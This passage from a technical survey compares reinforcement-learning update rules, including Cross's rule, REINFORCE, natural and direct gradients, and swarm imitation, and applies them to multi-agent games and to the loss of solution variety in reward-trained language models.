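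One of their examples is a version of matching pennies with two states. The players swap roles when the state changes, which happens whenever player 1 shows heads. Without exploration, players who cared only about the present round moved in closed cycles, while players who gave enough weight to the future behaved chaotically. With τ = 0.1, ten pairs of far-sighted players from different starting points all approached the equilibrium of showing heads half the time. Geng and colleagues proved that an equilibrium is stable exactly when τ exceeds the fastest rate at which small deviations would otherwise grow.

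Their other example is a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection ruins the environment. Both players then earn nothing until it recovers, with a 5 per cent chance each round. With little exploration (τ = 0.5), about half of the starting points led to lasting cooperation and the rest to defection. With τ = 1.5, all led to cooperation, because the players no longer became almost certain to defect and so had more chances to benefit from a healthy environment. Still more exploration weakened cooperation as well.

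These results come from equations for average behaviour. In the simulations of matching pennies, the step size for the probabilities was 100,000 times smaller than the one for the estimates. Even then, the simulated path in the chaotic case eventually diverged from the predicted one.

### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust a learner's choices in the direction that raises its average payoff. The classic example is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. In its simplest form, the learner has a score z_i for each action i and chooses that action with probability x_i = e^(z_i)/Σ e^(z_j).

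Let e_a be a list with 1 for the chosen action a and 0 for every other action. Both Cross's rule and REINFORCE use the vector u(e_a − x):

Cross: new x = x + θu(e_a − x)

REINFORCE: new z = z + θu(e_a − x).

The vector e_a − x appears in REINFORCE because it is the gradient of ln x_a with respect to the scores. If x = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, a success on action 1 raises a Cross learner's x to 0.55. A REINFORCE learner adds 0.05 to action 1's score and subtracts 0.05 from the other, which raises x to 0.525.

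The average of component i of u(e_a − x) is x_i(ū_i − ū). Under Cross's rule this is the motion of the probability, so the limit is the replicator equation. Under REINFORCE it is the motion of the score. A change in the scores moves x_i by x_i times the difference between its own score's change and the average change, so the limit becomes

dx_i/dt = x_i[x_i(ū_i − ū) − Σ x_j²(ū_j − ū)].

With two actions this reduces to 2x²(1 − x)²d, compared with x(1 − x)d for the replicator equation. REINFORCE therefore learns much more slowly when x is near 0 or 1.

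Another kind of gradient ascent changes the probabilities directly, without scores. Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls (2012), in *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that this method gives every action's payoff difference the same weight, while Cross's rule weights it by the action's probability. For two actions, the direct gradient moves x at a constant rate of d/2. With d = 0.2, the three methods compare as follows:

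| | Cross's rule | REINFORCE | Direct gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change at x = 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 0.1 |
| Rate of change at x = 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| Rate of change at x = 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Time from x = 0.01 to 0.5 | 23 | 270 | 5 |

REINFORCE is slow near the ends because it measures a step by the change in the scores, and when x is 0.01, even a large change in the scores has little effect on choices. The natural gradient instead measures a step by the change in the choice probabilities. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix F, which has entries x_i(1 − x_i) on the diagonal and −x_ix_j elsewhere. The ordinary gradient is F times the list of mean payoffs, so the natural gradient is that list, apart from a constant that shifts all scores equally and so doesn't change the probabilities. Each score then grows at rate ū_i,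 as under exponential weights, and the probabilities follow the replicator equation.

The slowness of REINFORCE has the advantage that the learner is certain to try action 1 again, even when x is small. Each success of action 2 then lowers the log odds of action 1 by only 2θx, so x falls roughly like 1/(2θp_Bn), where p_B is the success probability of action 2. Under Cross's rule x falls geometrically, so the learner may never try action 1 again. A natural-gradient learner that sees only its own payoffs must divide them by x_i, and it can then lock in to one action too.

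### A swarm as one learner

Börgers and Sarin replaced a population with a single learner, whereas *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) shows that a large group of simple imitators can act like one Cross learner. Each agent uses one action at a time. It picks another agent at random and copies that agent's action with a probability equal to the payoff that agent just received.

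Let x_i now be the share of agents using action i. Agents using other actions switch to i at a rate of x_i(1 − x_i)ū_i, and agents using i switch away at a rate of x_i Σ x_jū_j, where the sum runs over the other actions j. The share using i therefore changes at a rate of x_i(ū_i − ū), which is the expected motion of Cross's rule with θ = 1. If half the agents use each action in the running example, 15 per cent of all agents switch to action 1 and 10 per cent switch away from it, so the share using action 1 rises to 0.55.

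Soma and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple model of honeybees looking for a nest. Scouts that have found a better site dance for longer, and other bees visit the site advertised by the first dance they see. Individual bees do not compare sites or learn from their own payoffs. In the running example, action 1 gets 60 per cent of the dancing, so its share rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in one round. The shares follow the adjusted replicator equation, which divides the usual rate of change by the average payoff.

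The proofs assume an infinite, well-mixed swarm, in which luck averages out within each round. A swarm of N bees behaves more like a learner that combines N trials, each with a step size of about 1/N. In simulations with ten possible sites, 500 scouts followed the replicator equation closely and found the best site, but small swarms often settled on a worse one. Bees that only imitate each other cannot return to a site that every bee has abandoned. Real bees avoid this problem because some occasionally explore on their own.

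Vellinger, Antonic and Tuci (2025) show in *From Pheromones to Policies* that a change in conditions can cause serious problems. They simulated worms that mark food with a scent that attracts other worms. When the food moved to a different site, the swarm followed it in only 13 of 100 runs. Adding a minority of worms that ignored the scent restored the swarm's ability to move. Vellinger and colleagues call their rule equivalent to Cross's, but its step size depends on how much scent has accumulated, so it is closer to a Roth–Erev rule with forgetting.

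### Loss of variety in language models

Developers often train language models with a program that checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Many questions have several correct answers, which all earn the same reward, but training still tends to make the model give only a few of them most of the time.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured this with problems whose different solutions a program can tell apart. They compared a small model before and after training with three methods on five kinds of problem, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On programming problems, the model had solved 73 of 128 test questions in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, this number fell to as low as 22.

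More advanced models also showed little variety. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was always correct, but it gave an average of 1.16 different solutions per problem. This does not show that reward training caused the lack of variety, because there was no comparison with the same model before that training.

The replicator equation does not predict this loss, because two equally good answers grow at the same proportional rate and the ratio between them stays constant. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss does occur under the ordinary softmax gradient, where the more common of several equally good best options keeps gaining on the others as long as some other option is worse.

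Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong one with probability 0.5. The average reward is 0.5, so the scores of the correct answers rise at rates of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. By the time 99 per cent of answers are correct, the ratio of their probabilities has grown from 1.5 to about 4.8, whereas under the natural gradient it would still be 1.5.

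A model with only two actions cannot show this effect. If both are correct, both earn the average reward, so the expected change in their probabilities is zero. If only one is correct, there is no other correct answer to compare it with. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same softmax equation and conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. But equally rewarded answers collapse only if there is also at least one worse answer, or if chance shifts their probabilities. They also describe the effect as independent of entropy bonuses, but a bonus changes the objective, and with one like that of Geng and colleagues, equally good answers end up equally likely.

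Chance can reduce variety even when no option starts with an advantage. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a small test in which three correct answers started out equally likely, but training collapsed to one of them because random sampling favoured it early and later updates reinforced it. A Cross learner with two equally good actions also ends up always choosing one of them.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the probability of the answer that earned it. The probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards, so equally good answers become equally common. In a test on a two-dimensional grid, this reduced the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. But when rewards differ, the method produces probability matching, so in the running example it would lead to x = 0.6, as the reward-penalty rule does. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead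 save one example of each correct solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally, which improved accuracy and variety.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives how entropy, a measure of the variety of choices, changes during training. It falls when likely choices do better than average and can rise when unlikely ones do. Some of the entropy loss measured in the paper came from common training software rounding certain numbers to 16 bits, which makes increases in the probability of rare choices reach their permitted limit too soon.

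All of these derivations simplify how a language model learns. They usually give each answer its own score, but a real model produces an answer word by word and uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) therefore describes the replicator equation as an idealisation that makes the mathematics easier, not as the effect of ordinary gradient updates.
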